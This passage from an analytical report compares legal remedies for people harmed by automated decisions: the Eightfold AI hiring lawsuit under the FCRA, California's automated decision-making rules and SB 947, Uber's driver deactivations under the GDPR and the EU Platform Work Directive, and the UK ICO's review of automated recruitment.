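The FCRA gives job applicants a better chance to correct mistakes than it gives borrowers. An employer needs an applicant's written permission to obtain a consumer report about her, and must give her a copy and a summary of her rights before rejecting her because of the report. This lets her point out an error while the job is still open. But these rights apply only to consumer reports, and a lawsuit against Eightfold AI, which sells hiring software to large employers, will test whether an AI-generated score is one.

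Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the company in California on 20 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). Their law firm's filing, Outten & Golden's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, describes a process that applicants mostly can't see:

1. Someone applies for a job on an employer's website.
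2. Eightfold's software combines the application with information from the employer and from third-party sources online.
3. It ranks the applicant from 0 to 5 on "likelihood of success".
4. Recruiters typically look only at the people with high rankings, and often discard the others unread.

The data allegedly include social media profiles, location data, and internet and device activity that applicants didn't include in their applications. Eightfold's software also labels people "team player" or "introvert", according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). The plaintiffs say that applicants can't see or correct the third-party data and may not know that Eightfold exists.

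The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold meets the Act's definition of a consumer reporting agency, which is any company that regularly engages, for a fee, in "assembling or evaluating" information about consumers to supply reports to others. Those reports can concern someone's character or personal characteristics as well as their debts, and they count if an employer uses them to judge a person for a job. The plaintiffs also rely on a 1975 California law on investigative consumer reports and on the state's unfair competition law.

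The National Law Review points out that the plaintiffs don't have to prove the scores were biased, only that Eightfold compiled consumer reports without following the required procedures. Damages run from $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so one violation for each of a million applicants would total between $100 million and $1 billion.

Eightfold denies the allegations. It told the press that its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers". In April it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that employers build its software into their own HR systems for internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). On this view, the Act doesn't apply to Eightfold, just as it wouldn't apply to the maker of a spreadsheet that a recruiter uses to rank candidates.

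The case against Eightfold depends largely on how the company uses each kind of data. The complaint quotes marketing in which Eightfold advertises more than 1.5 billion data points and public sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub. If the software looks up Bhaumik's own profiles and uses them in her score, Eightfold resembles a firm that compiles dossiers. If the software was trained on a billion other people's careers and then scored only the résumé Bhaumik submitted, the company has a much better case. The marketing quotations are consistent with both possibilities.

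The plaintiffs have an argument even if Eightfold used the outside data only for training. They cite a 2024 circular on hiring scores in which the CFPB said that collecting consumer data to train a scoring algorithm could be enough to make a company a consumer reporting agency. But the CFPB withdrew that circular too, eight months before the plaintiffs sued. A judge may still find the reasoning persuasive, but the regulator that administers the Act no longer backs it.

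Eightfold moved the case to federal court in the Northern District of California on 2 March 2026, according to the training company AI CERTs. No ruling has been reported on whether the Act applies, and *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still treated the question as open on 1 October.

If the plaintiffs win, an employer will have to show an applicant the report before rejecting her because of an Eightfold score, and then name Eightfold in the notice. The employer still won't have to reconsider her, but a recruiter who hears about a mistake before deciding can act on it more easily than a lender that hears about one a month after refusing a loan.

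### California's regulations: who has to comply

California's privacy regulator announced the final approval of its rules on 23 September 2025, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*, and they took effect in January 2026. Businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on that technology, according to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips.

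The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define a significant decision as one that provides or denies lending or other financial services, housing, education, work or pay, or healthcare. To be covered, the technology must "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". It doesn't meet this test if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. California's test is binding, while a similar one used by Europe's data protection authorities appears only in guidelines.

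California's rules don't cover government agencies, so they wouldn't apply to a system like Robodebt there. They probably don't cover most ordinary consumer loans either, even though lending is on the list. The regulations implement the California Consumer Privacy Act, which exempts personal data that financial firms handle under the federal financial privacy law, and the use of consumer reports to the extent that the FCRA regulates it. The woman with the phone bill would therefore gain little by moving from Ohio to Los Angeles.

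The rules matter more at work. Suppose a warehouse company's software suspends a packer for three days without pay because door records show her leaving early. The records came from the building's security firm, which had confused her with a colleague.

### Notice, opt-out or appeal

Her employer has to give her a *pre-use notice* before it uses the software on her data. The notice must describe the specific purpose, and "to make a significant decision" is too generic. It also has to explain how the software works, which categories of personal information affect the output, and how the employer uses that output. The employer can put these details behind a link, and it doesn't have to reveal trade secrets or name its data sources.

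The notice must also explain how to opt out. A business that deals with people online has to provide an opt-out form through a link with a title such as "Opt-out of Automated Decisionmaking Technology". It can't require an account to use the form, and a cookie banner isn't enough. If the packer opts out before the software processes her data, the employer can't start that processing. If she opts out later, the employer has to stop within 15 business days. But the regulations don't require the employer to undo a decision the software has already made, so opting out after the suspension won't get her pay back.

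An employer can avoid offering the opt-out by providing an appeal to "a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision". This reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output of the software that made the decision;
- analyse that output and any other information relevant to changing the decision;
- consider whatever the person sends in support of the appeal;
- have the authority to change the decision as a result.

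The appeal must be simple to make, with as few steps as possible. These are the conditions Binns and Gallo took from the European guidelines, plus a requirement that the reviewer understand the software. The employer chooses whether to offer an appeal or an opt-out, but an appeal is more useful to the packer because the reviewer can compare the door records with her shift and restore her pay.

For some decisions, an employer may not have to offer an opt-out or a human appeal. The regulations contain exceptions for hiring and admissions, and for allocating work and pay. An employer can rely on them if it uses the technology only for that purpose, and the technology works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The exceptions don't specify who has to establish that it works, so in practice the employer will judge that first. An applicant rejected by software may therefore have no appeal, although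 the employer must state in the pre-use notice which exception it is relying on. The exceptions don't cover suspensions, dismissals or promotions.

The timing is poor as well. The employer has to include appeal instructions in the pre-use notice, which the packer may have received months earlier, and the rules on automated decisions don't require it to repeat them when it suspends her. She will be back at work on 4 March 2027. If she appeals on Monday 1 March, the employer has until 15 March to confirm that it has received the appeal and until 15 April to answer it, or until 30 May with an extension.

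### How she can trace the door records

The packer can also request information about the decision. Her employer then has to explain in plain language why it used the software, what logic the software applied to her data, and how the company used the output to decide. If she learns that a recorded early departure on 24 February triggered the suspension, she can show that she was still packing orders that afternoon. The same 45- and 90-day limits apply, so she shouldn't wait for the answer before appealing.

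Here again, the employer can leave out trade secrets. If it refuses part of the request because of an exception, it has to explain why. Unlike a company in the EU, it doesn't have to submit the material to a regulator or court for a decision.

The access request doesn't cover sources. A separate request, the *request to know*, covers only categories of sources, such as "data brokers" or "government entities". To get a name, she has to request a correction to the records. An employer that isn't the source of the disputed information must then give her the name of whoever supplied it "or in the alternative" inform the supplier that the information is wrong. So the employer could notify the security firm of the error and never tell her which firm it was.

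The rules on correction are otherwise quite favourable to her. If the employer isn't the source of the records and has no documents to support them, her word may be enough to establish that they are wrong. After correcting them, the employer has to make sure that the next delivery of data doesn't overwrite the correction. In the loan example, this would stop the deleted phone bill from reappearing a month later.

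### SB 947: dismissal and discipline

A newer California law requires a notice at the time of the decision. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier attempt, SB 7, in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026), but signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 July 2027 and bars employers, including public ones, from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the output using the underlying data or other evidence, such as work product or witness interviews, and can't use an output that nobody can corroborate. When it informs the employee of the decision, it must also tell her in a separate written notice that it relied primarily on the system, that a human reviewed the decision,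 and whom to contact for more information. The employee can request a description of her own data that the system used. But the contact person doesn't need the power to change anything, and the law sets no deadline for an answer and provides no internal appeal. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

The two sets of California rules may interact badly. SB 947 leaves the privacy regulations in place, so the packer might get both a contact in the suspension notice and an appeal to a reviewer, unless the manager's corroboration of the output counts as human involvement under the regulations. It counts if the manager understands the output, weighs the other evidence and has authority to change the decision. The software is then no longer automated decision-making technology, and she loses the appeal and the access right. A careful check before the suspension may be worth more to her than an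 appeal six weeks later. She is worse off if the manager checks the faulty door records against themselves, which SB 947 seems to allow, and the employer then argues that this was a full human review.

### Federal and Californian rules compared

| | Federal credit rules | California's privacy regulations | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | The lender names the reporting agency when it gives notice of the refusal; the agency discloses its own sources on request | Categories of data in advance; the supplier's name only after a correction request, and not always then | A description of the employee's own data on request, without its source |
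| Contact route | The agency, which can correct its file, and sometimes an office at the lender that gives reasons | A reviewer who can overturn the decision, unless the business offers an opt-out or relies on another exception | A person who can give information |
| Speed | Refusal notice within 30 days of a complete application; 30 to 45 days for a dispute | 45 days for an appeal, or 90 with an extension | Notice together with the decision; no deadline for answering questions |

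Because California exempts so much of the data that the FCRA covers, few people can combine the federal right to a named source with the state's appeal. A borrower can mostly rely only on the federal rules, and the packer mostly on California's. Lenders already send a notice with the bureau's phone number, so to close the gap for borrowers they would only have to add the number of an underwriter who can reopen the application.

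All the deadlines are too long for someone who needs the money this week. A dispute with a bureau can take 45 days, and an appeal in California can take 90. Neither set of rules has a faster track for urgent cases or suspends the decision in the meantime.

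## Uber's driver deactivations and the EU rule on a contact person

Uber calls shutting a driver out of its app *deactivation*, which can be temporary or permanent. The driver loses his income immediately, so a review that takes 45 or 90 days may come after he has missed several car payments. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for letting software deactivate drivers on its own. Uber has appealed. In an earlier lawsuit in Amsterdam, Uber said two employees had decided each case, but the appeal court wasn't convinced that their role was more than symbolic.

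A newer EU law, the Platform Work Directive, entitles many people who work through apps to written reasons, a contact person and, if they ask for a review, a reply within two weeks. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and only four did so on time.

### From a flag to a blocked account

Uber's systems tracked how people drove and how passengers rated them, according to the trade news site PPC Land. The data therefore came mostly from the driver's own use of the app and from the passengers he carried. On the Dutch regulator's account, it could cost him his account in two ways:

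- If the software suspected fraud, it suspended him. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report, gives two examples of what the software looked for: unnecessary detours that raised the fare, and trips that a driver accepted without intending to complete them.
- If his customer ratings were too low, it suspended him, and if they stayed low, it removed him permanently.

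Suspected fraud could lead to permanent removal too, but Uber says that it never took this step without human review.

One of the fraud rules concerned cancellation fees, which a driver can receive when a ride is cancelled. The software counted a driver's cancellation fees and completed rides over a given period and calculated the ratio between them. A disproportionate number of fees in a short time triggered a fraud signal. But a driver who waits outside a station where passengers often change their minds could trigger the same signal as one who provokes cancellations.

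Detours raise the same problem. Suppose a driver in Lyon leaves the motorway because a tunnel is closed, and the software flags the extra nine kilometres as an attempt to inflate the fare. The location data is correct, and he knows where it came from. To clear his name, he needs to know which trip the software flagged and to reach someone who can look up the closure and unblock his account.

Each of the four drivers who sued Uber in Amsterdam had received a message saying that Uber had deactivated his account for fraudulent activities, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. Only one message described the driver's alleged behaviour. Uber told all four that the decision was final and that they could not get their accounts back. Its privacy notice stated in general terms that it used automated decision-making to deactivate users who committed fraud,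 so a driver could not learn from it what he was accused of doing.

The accusation could also have consequences for a driver outside Uber. In an email of 4 August 2020, the company told one driver that it might notify the police if his activity could be a criminal offence. The email appears in a passage of the appeal judgment translated in Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023). Worker Info Exchange, which helps platform workers obtain their data, brought the case in support of the drivers.

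### Two courts on the same risk team

The drivers at first lost on the main point. On 11 March 2021 an Amsterdam court considered Uber's explanation that software only detected possible fraud, which a specialised team then investigated. *March 2021*, from WageIndicator, also records that two employees of that team had to agree before a driver was deactivated. According to the law firm De Clercq, the court therefore accepted that people had been meaningfully involved and that the decisions were not solely automated.

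On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about three of the four drivers. Uber gave the court much the same account. It said that a program called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and that two members of the operational risk team made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts and circumstances beyond the software's output before confirming or ruling out fraud.

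On paper, this procedure would pass most of the tests for human involvement described so far, but Uber offered too little evidence of what the team, based in Kraków, had actually done:

- It didn't explain how the employees had influenced the decisions.
- It didn't make clear what qualifications and knowledge they had.
- Nothing indicated that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side.
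- The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and only then decided whether to remove him, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

The court concluded that Uber had not shown the team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The employees may still have examined some files carefully, but a company that relies on human involvement has to be able to prove it, and a protocol describing what staff should do doesn't prove that they did it. A log of which trips the reviewer opened, what he compared them with and how often he rejected a flag would have been much better evidence.

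Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before deactivating his account, and the court found that this made actual human involvement sufficiently plausible. The interview was the only point at which a driver could have mentioned something like a closed tunnel before losing his income, though it didn't guarantee a correct decision.

The court readily found that the decisions were serious enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. The drivers could no longer earn through the app or recoup what they had invested, the allegations might affect their taxi licences, and Uber had ended their contracts.

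A separate Amsterdam judgment from February 2021 did order Uber to reinstate drivers. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the court also awarded €100,474 in damages and set a penalty of €5,000 for each day Uber failed to comply, up to €50,000. But the court ruled by default because Uber didn't attend the hearing, so the judgment is weak evidence of how a court would rule after hearing both sides. Uber said it hadn't known about the case and applied to have the judgment set aside.

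### What Uber had to disclose

The appeal court ordered Uber to give the drivers access to the personal data behind the deactivations, so that they could check whether it was accurate and whether Uber had used it lawfully. Uber also had to explain the automated part of the decision. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the rulings, quotes the standard, which required Uber to disclose the factors it took into account and their respective weight "at an aggregate level". The driver in Lyon wouldn't get the formula, but he would learn, for instance, that the software had counted two long detours against him and that detours mattered more than cancellations.

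Uber had refused, arguing that the information contained trade secrets about its fraud detection, which cheats could use to avoid being caught and competitors could exploit. The court rejected this for two reasons. The exception Uber relied on limits a person's right to a copy of their data, not their right to know about automated decision-making. Dutch law also lets a company refuse an access request to protect the rights of others, but only if the refusal is necessary and proportionate. Withholding everything did not meet that test, because Uber could have given a partial explanation. The EU's Court of Justice has since dealt with the same defence in credit scoring by requiring companies to submit disputed secrets to an authority or court.

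Uber has some reason to worry about cheats, but as with credit scores, explaining one person's result reveals much less than disclosing the whole rule. Uber could tell a driver that 30 cancellation fees in a week triggered the flag without revealing the threshold.

The interviewed driver got no such explanation. The court read the GDPR's right to information about the logic of a decision as covering only solely automated decisions, and his no longer counted as one. Metikoš criticises this reading because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. He points out that Austria's data protection authority had taken the broader view in 2020. The narrow reading gives platforms an incentive to add a short interview, which lets them avoid both the prohibition on automated decisions and the duty to explain how their software flagged a driver.

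### The penalty for an incomplete answer

Uber didn't fully comply with the order. On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court held that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties for failing to inform two of the drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. The total corresponds to 146 days at €4,000 a day, and it kept growing with no upper limit until Uber complied.

The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), whose members the lawsuit supported, reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber had given the two drivers more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already found insufficient, but nothing about the automated part of the decision. Uber continued to argue that it needed to protect its security and trade secrets, and that the decisions hadn't been automated. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Uber said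 that "very specific circumstances" had caused the system to flag the accounts and that a human team had reviewed them. The judge wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to avoid revealing its business model.

The court did accept Uber's explanation of the cancellation-fee rule to another driver, calling it clear and, for the time being, sufficient. Uber had told him the rule's three inputs and why the rule applied to him. This fits into a short paragraph that Uber could have sent with the deactivation message, but drivers had to go through two levels of court to get an explanation of this kind.

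### The €824,990,000 fine

In 2020 a human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained on behalf of 171 Uber drivers to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The AP dealt with the drivers' complaints one at a time. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists a €10 million fine in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and a €290 million fine in July 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

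The smaller of those fines concerned how Uber gave drivers information about their data. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023) found that Uber offered its guidance notes to drivers only in English and answered access requests in a form that wasn't easily accessible. So a French driver could receive all of his data and still be unable to find the trip that had got him into trouble.

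The AP's decision on deactivations is dated 17 August 2026, and the authority announced it four days later. It covers conduct from 2018 to 2022, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. News reports that begin the period in 2020 seem to have used the date of the complaint. The AP found that Uber broke the prohibition on solely automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR when its software suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or removed them for low ratings. It also found that Uber failed to tell drivers enough about automated decision-making, as Article 13 requires.

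The AP's finding on human involvement is simpler than the appeal court's. The CNIL's summary describes a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process", so the AP didn't have to judge whether an employee in Kraków had done enough. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that drivers lost their income "from one moment to the next". On this view, even a temporary suspension significantly affected drivers, because they couldn't earn anything through Uber until it ended.

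Uber called the fine disproportionate and disputed much of the case. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it didn't permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. It also denied that it had ever automated permanent deactivations, which contradicts the AP's finding on low ratings. Uber said that only a small number of drivers were affected, and that in 2021 it deactivated 126 people in Europe because of low ratings. It added that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute a suspension.

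DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" removed drivers permanently through automated systems alone, which would imply that it once had. Sterling reports that Uber flatly denied the practice. The difference may only be loose paraphrasing, but it concerns the most serious allegation in the case, and the courts will probably have to settle it.

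The figure of 126 drivers covers one cause of deactivation in one year out of five, and it leaves out everyone whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. More than 126 people complained in France alone. The fine comes to about €6.5 million for each of the 126 drivers, but the AP didn't set it per driver. It calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025, as the GDPR allows, and this explains the size of the fine better than any count of drivers does.

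Uber's point about brief suspensions is stronger, although it bears more on how serious the violation was than on whether there was one. A driver who takes home €150 a day loses €450 in a three-day suspension, which would leave some drivers unable to pay their rent. A driver who has just received the notice also doesn't know whether the suspension will last three days or three months.

The EDPB reported on 8 October 2026 that Uber had stopped the violations and filed an appeal, and that there was no final court decision. The drivers receive nothing from the fine, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers request their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

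### Articles 9 to 11 of the Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, regulates companies that use automated systems to organise paid work through an app or website. Most of its rules on these systems protect the self-employed as well as employees. The rules also cover systems that only support a decision, so a platform can't avoid them by adding an interview or a second signature.

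Article 9 requires the platform to give each worker, by their first working day, a document listing the categories of data its systems use, the main parameters and their relative importance, and the grounds on which it suspends or terminates accounts. The platform must also update workers before changes that affect working conditions, and provide the information again whenever they ask. This is much more information than the general sentence in Uber's old privacy notice gave.

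The article requires platforms to disclose categories of data, though, not the source of a particular item. For example, a platform must say that it monitors customers' evaluations, but not who gave a driver a one-star rating. To find that out, the driver would have to use the GDPR, and the passenger's right to privacy may be an obstacle. He usually doesn't need the name. To answer a complaint about dangerous driving on 24 February, he needs the date, the trip and what the passenger said.

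Article 10 requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee the effects of automated decisions. Those people need the competence, training and authority to override the software, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. This protection addresses the incentive problem that Binns and Gallo raised. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account "shall be taken by a human being". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exceptions for contracts or consent.

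After a decision, Article 11 requires the platform to explain it, orally or in writing, without undue delay, and to give the worker access to a contact person who can discuss the facts, circumstances and reasons behind it. For a suspension, a termination or a refusal to pay, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker or a representative can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise and substantiated written reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or offer adequate compensation if correction isn't possible.

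Suppose that France had put these rules into law, and that a platform suspended the driver in Lyon on Monday 1 March 2027:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| His first working day | The platform has already told him that it monitors routes and that suspected fare inflation is a ground for suspension |
| 1 March | A person decides to suspend him, and he receives written reasons the same day |
| From 1 March | He can speak to the contact person and send proof that the tunnel was closed |
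| 10 March | He asks for a review |
| 15 March | Last day for the platform to correct the decision, if it infringed his rights |
| 24 March | Last day for the platform to answer his request |

The last two deadlines run from different dates. The platform has two weeks from the request to reply, but two weeks from the adoption of the decision to correct it. A driver who waits a few days before asking could therefore receive an answer after the deadline for correction has passed. To be sure of meeting both deadlines, a platform has to treat the earlier one as the limit, and a driver should ask for a review on the day he is suspended.

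The contact person also has less power than the title may suggest. Article 11 requires them to have "the competence, training and authority necessary to exercise that function", and the function is to discuss and clarify the decision. A platform could therefore appoint someone who can explain a suspension but can't lift it. The directive doesn't specify who must carry out the review. It would be sensible to give the contact person direct access to the staff who can override the software under Article 10, or to appoint those staff as contact persons.

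Even so, these rules combine the written reasons, the conversation and the review more closely than any of the laws on loans do. The two-week limit is about half the month the GDPR ordinarily allows, and it can't be extended. Two weeks is still long for someone who lives on weekly earnings, and the directive doesn't require the platform to restore their account while it considers the request.

### Who is left out

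Article 11 doesn't apply to people who are also "business users" under Regulation (EU) 2019/1150, a law on fairness for businesses that sell through online platforms. Broadly, a business user is someone who offers goods or services to consumers through such a platform in a commercial or professional capacity. A self-employed Uber driver who sells rides to passengers seems to fit that description, at least if the regulation covers Uber's app. The driver would then lose Article 11's contact person, written reasons and two-week limit, and have to rely on the regulation's own rules about reasons and complaints.

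The directive doesn't settle whether drivers like him are business users. If they are, the exclusion removes many of the people for whom Article 11 would matter most, so national laws should state clearly whether these drivers are business users. Articles 9 and 10 apply either way, so a person would still have to make any decision to suspend him.

Employment status therefore matters. The directive requires countries to presume that a worker is an employee when the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls him, unless the platform proves otherwise. But the presumption may not settle the status of all drivers at once. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat all Uber drivers as employees, according to Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions. Some drivers had sided with Uber, arguing that they were independent entrepreneurs.

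### Four countries out of 27

As with the Consumer Credit Directive, drivers depend on their own country's implementing law. Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had theirs in place by 2 December 2026, according to a count by the news site EUobserver that Haász (2026) summarises in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. In the EUobserver report, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, Stawiska (2026) adds that unions fear some of the other countries will use the occasion to weaken existing labour laws.

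Among the rest, Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia have adopted parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status. About ten others had finished consultations or published a plan. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) wrote in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. France was still drafting its law, which its labour minister had said would be late.

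The European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). If a country doesn't, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, which can fine it. Simet and Bacciarelli mention that Germany was fined €34 million in 2025 over a late law on whistleblowers. Such cases take years, and the money doesn't go to workers.

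### Would the directive have helped the Uber drivers?

The directive would have given the British drivers in the Amsterdam lawsuit no rights, because it covers only work performed in the EU. They would now depend on the UK's own safeguards, which have a one-month limit. The driver from Portugal would qualify once Portugal adopts the rules, unless he is a business user.

For drivers covered by Article 11, the biggest change would be a faster answer. If the man who received Uber's email on 4 August 2020 had asked for a review that day, the company would have had to reply by 18 August. Instead, the appeal court ruled in April 2023, and two drivers were still waiting for a proper explanation in October. The three who received only a vague accusation would also have been entitled to written reasons on the day they lost their accounts. A platform might still give only "fraudulent activities" as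 its reason, but that would hardly count as a precise and substantiated reply once the driver asked for a review.

The directive would also have weakened Uber's trade secret argument. Platforms have to disclose their main parameters and the relative importance of each before anyone is suspended, and the articles on information and review contain no exception for business secrets. The interviewed driver would also have benefited, because the right to an explanation applies even when software only supports a decision.

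The French drivers' case looks simpler, since Article 10(5) plainly forbids software from suspending someone by itself. But if the AP is right, the GDPR already forbade this, and Uber's software did it for years. The new rule mainly stops platforms from arguing that automatic suspension is necessary for their contracts with drivers, or that a short suspension is too minor to count.

Platforms sometimes have to suspend a driver at once, for example when a passenger reports at two in the morning that the driver is drunk. The directive makes no exception for such cases, so a platform needs staff on duty at night who can review the report and suspend the account. That costs money, but it is reasonable to expect it of a company that takes bookings around the clock. For a suspected detour, where the harm is a few euros, the platform rarely needs to suspend the driver before asking him about it.

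The Kraków problem could still recur. Article 10(5) requires a human being to take the decision, as Uber's two employees formally did, but doesn't say how carefully. A platform could have staff confirm hundreds of flags a day and claim to comply, and a driver would again need a court or regulator to find out what those staff had looked at. The duties to employ enough trained people and to evaluate the system's decisions every two years should make this harder to hide. The contact person should too, because someone who has to explain a suspension to the driver will soon notice if nobody examined the trip.

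Mistakes seem common enough to make that conversation worthwhile. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared. The survey relies on workers' own reports, and Texas has different laws and perhaps different practices, so it doesn't give an error rate for Europe.

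Enforcement of the directive may matter more than its wording. James Farrar, then the ADCU's general secretary, warned in 2023 that the proposed directive would be "a pointless paper tiger" unless governments enforced it. He had just seen Uber fail to comply fully with a direct court order. The final text lets data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 on data protection matters, with the same maximum fines as under the GDPR. The AP has shown that it will impose fines of that size, but its decision came six years after the French complaint. A driver who gets no answer after two weeks will need something much faster, such as an emergency court order or a labour inspector who can telephone the platform.

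## Automated hiring in the United Kingdom: what the regulator found

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, concluded in *Recruitment rewired* (31 March 2026) that many employers using automated hiring tools are probably rejecting people without meaningful human involvement. Those candidates were entitled to safeguards such as an explanation and human intervention, but the ICO found that employers generally hadn't put them in place. Many British employers say that their software only scores applicants and that a manager decides. Uber similarly told a Dutch court that two employees decided each deactivation, but it couldn't prove that they had done more than approve what the software flagged.

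### How the ICO chose the employers

The ICO contacted 37 employers during 2025, according to the *Introduction* to its report. It found them through web searches and customer case studies on the websites of more than ten vendors, then checked the employers' privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions. It chose employers to cover a range of sectors, vendors and recruitment stages. It held 16 video meetings and 21 discussions by email, and employers sent it documents such as privacy notices and risk assessments.

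Most of the employers thought the rules on automated decisions didn't apply to them. The ICO disagreed in 16 of the 37 cases (43 per cent). That share is a poor estimate for British employers in general, because the ICO had looked for companies likely to use such tools. The ICO may also have missed some cases among the 37, since taking part was voluntary and it didn't audit or investigate the companies.

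The ICO didn't study outcomes either, so it doesn't know how many suitable people the software turned away. It also didn't name any employer or tool, so a rejected candidate can't find out whether hers was one of the 16.

Other evidence suggests the practice is common. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) cites another survey, by the Institute of Student Employers, in which 70 per cent of employers expected to use more automation and AI in recruitment over the next five years.

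### One application, from sifting to rejection

Employers mostly used the tools for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate or early-career posts, according to the ICO's *Key findings*. They usually used them early in the hiring process, before anyone had met the candidate. The tools scored CVs, written answers and interview transcripts, ran behavioural games and psychometric tests, and sometimes analysed candidates' language and tone in video interviews to predict their personality. The ICO saw no tools that used biometric data, for instance to detect emotions.

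One of the ICO's examples is a company that receives about 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate places. Suppose a history graduate applies. The steps below are based on the fit-score example in the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, with invented figures:

1. He answers yes-or-no questions about his right to work in the UK and his qualifications. The software rejects 1,000 people who answer "no".
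2. He answers a chatbot's interview questions. The vendor's software compares his answers with traits that a hiring manager chose in advance, such as adaptability, and gives him 61 out of 100.
3. The software emails a rejection to 2,500 people who scored less than 50.
4. It ranks the other 6,500 on the manager's dashboard, where he is number 2,140.
5. The manager reads the top 600 applications and invites 300 people to interview.
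6. She selects everyone else on the list and clicks "reject". He receives an email with her name at the bottom.

The manager never opened his application, so his score alone decided the outcome, even though the employer can truthfully say that she rejected him and its records will show her click. On the ICO's reasoning, his rejection was as much an automated decision as the 2,500 that the software sent out by itself. In total, 8,400 people were eliminated without anyone considering what they had written. By the same reasoning, the manager's rejections of the 300 people whose applications she read were not automated decisions, provided that she weighed their answers and felt free to disagree with the score.

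Telling managers to review every candidate doesn't guarantee a meaningful review. In a case study from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool marked candidates red, amber or green. The manager had learned in training to review all the scores, but she concentrated on the greens and only glanced at the reds before rejecting them, which the ICO called rubber-stamping.

Employers could not consistently show the ICO how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores. *Automated Recruitment* (2026), a blog post by the compliance company Privacy Track, points out that a tool can decide the outcome without rejecting anyone, by hiding low-ranked candidates from the recruiter's default view.

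The ICO treats the first step like its payment-card example, as a fixed rule rather than a decision. This is reasonable for the right to work but harder to accept for qualifications, where a candidate with a foreign diploma may answer "no" to a question that a recruiter would have answered "yes". If the ICO is correct, she has no right to human intervention, so an employer should let candidates explain their answers before the software rejects them.

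### What candidates could find out

The company tells the history graduate by email that it received many strong applications. He assumes that the manager read his, so it wouldn't occur to him to ask for human intervention. He can't dispute a score he has never heard of, and if the chatbot cut off half of one answer, he won't think to mention it. Even if the employer had a well-staffed review team and a working form, he would never use them.

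The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* describes three employers that each had part of what he would need:

| Tool | What the employer provided | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Software that scored CVs and written applications | A privacy policy that listed candidates' rights and said screening "may be automated" | A clear statement of whether software made decisions, and any information about the individual's result |
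| Behavioural games | A privacy notice that disclosed automated decisions and linked to a form for requesting human intervention | Any pointer to the notice during recruitment, an explanation of the logic, and information about the individual's result |
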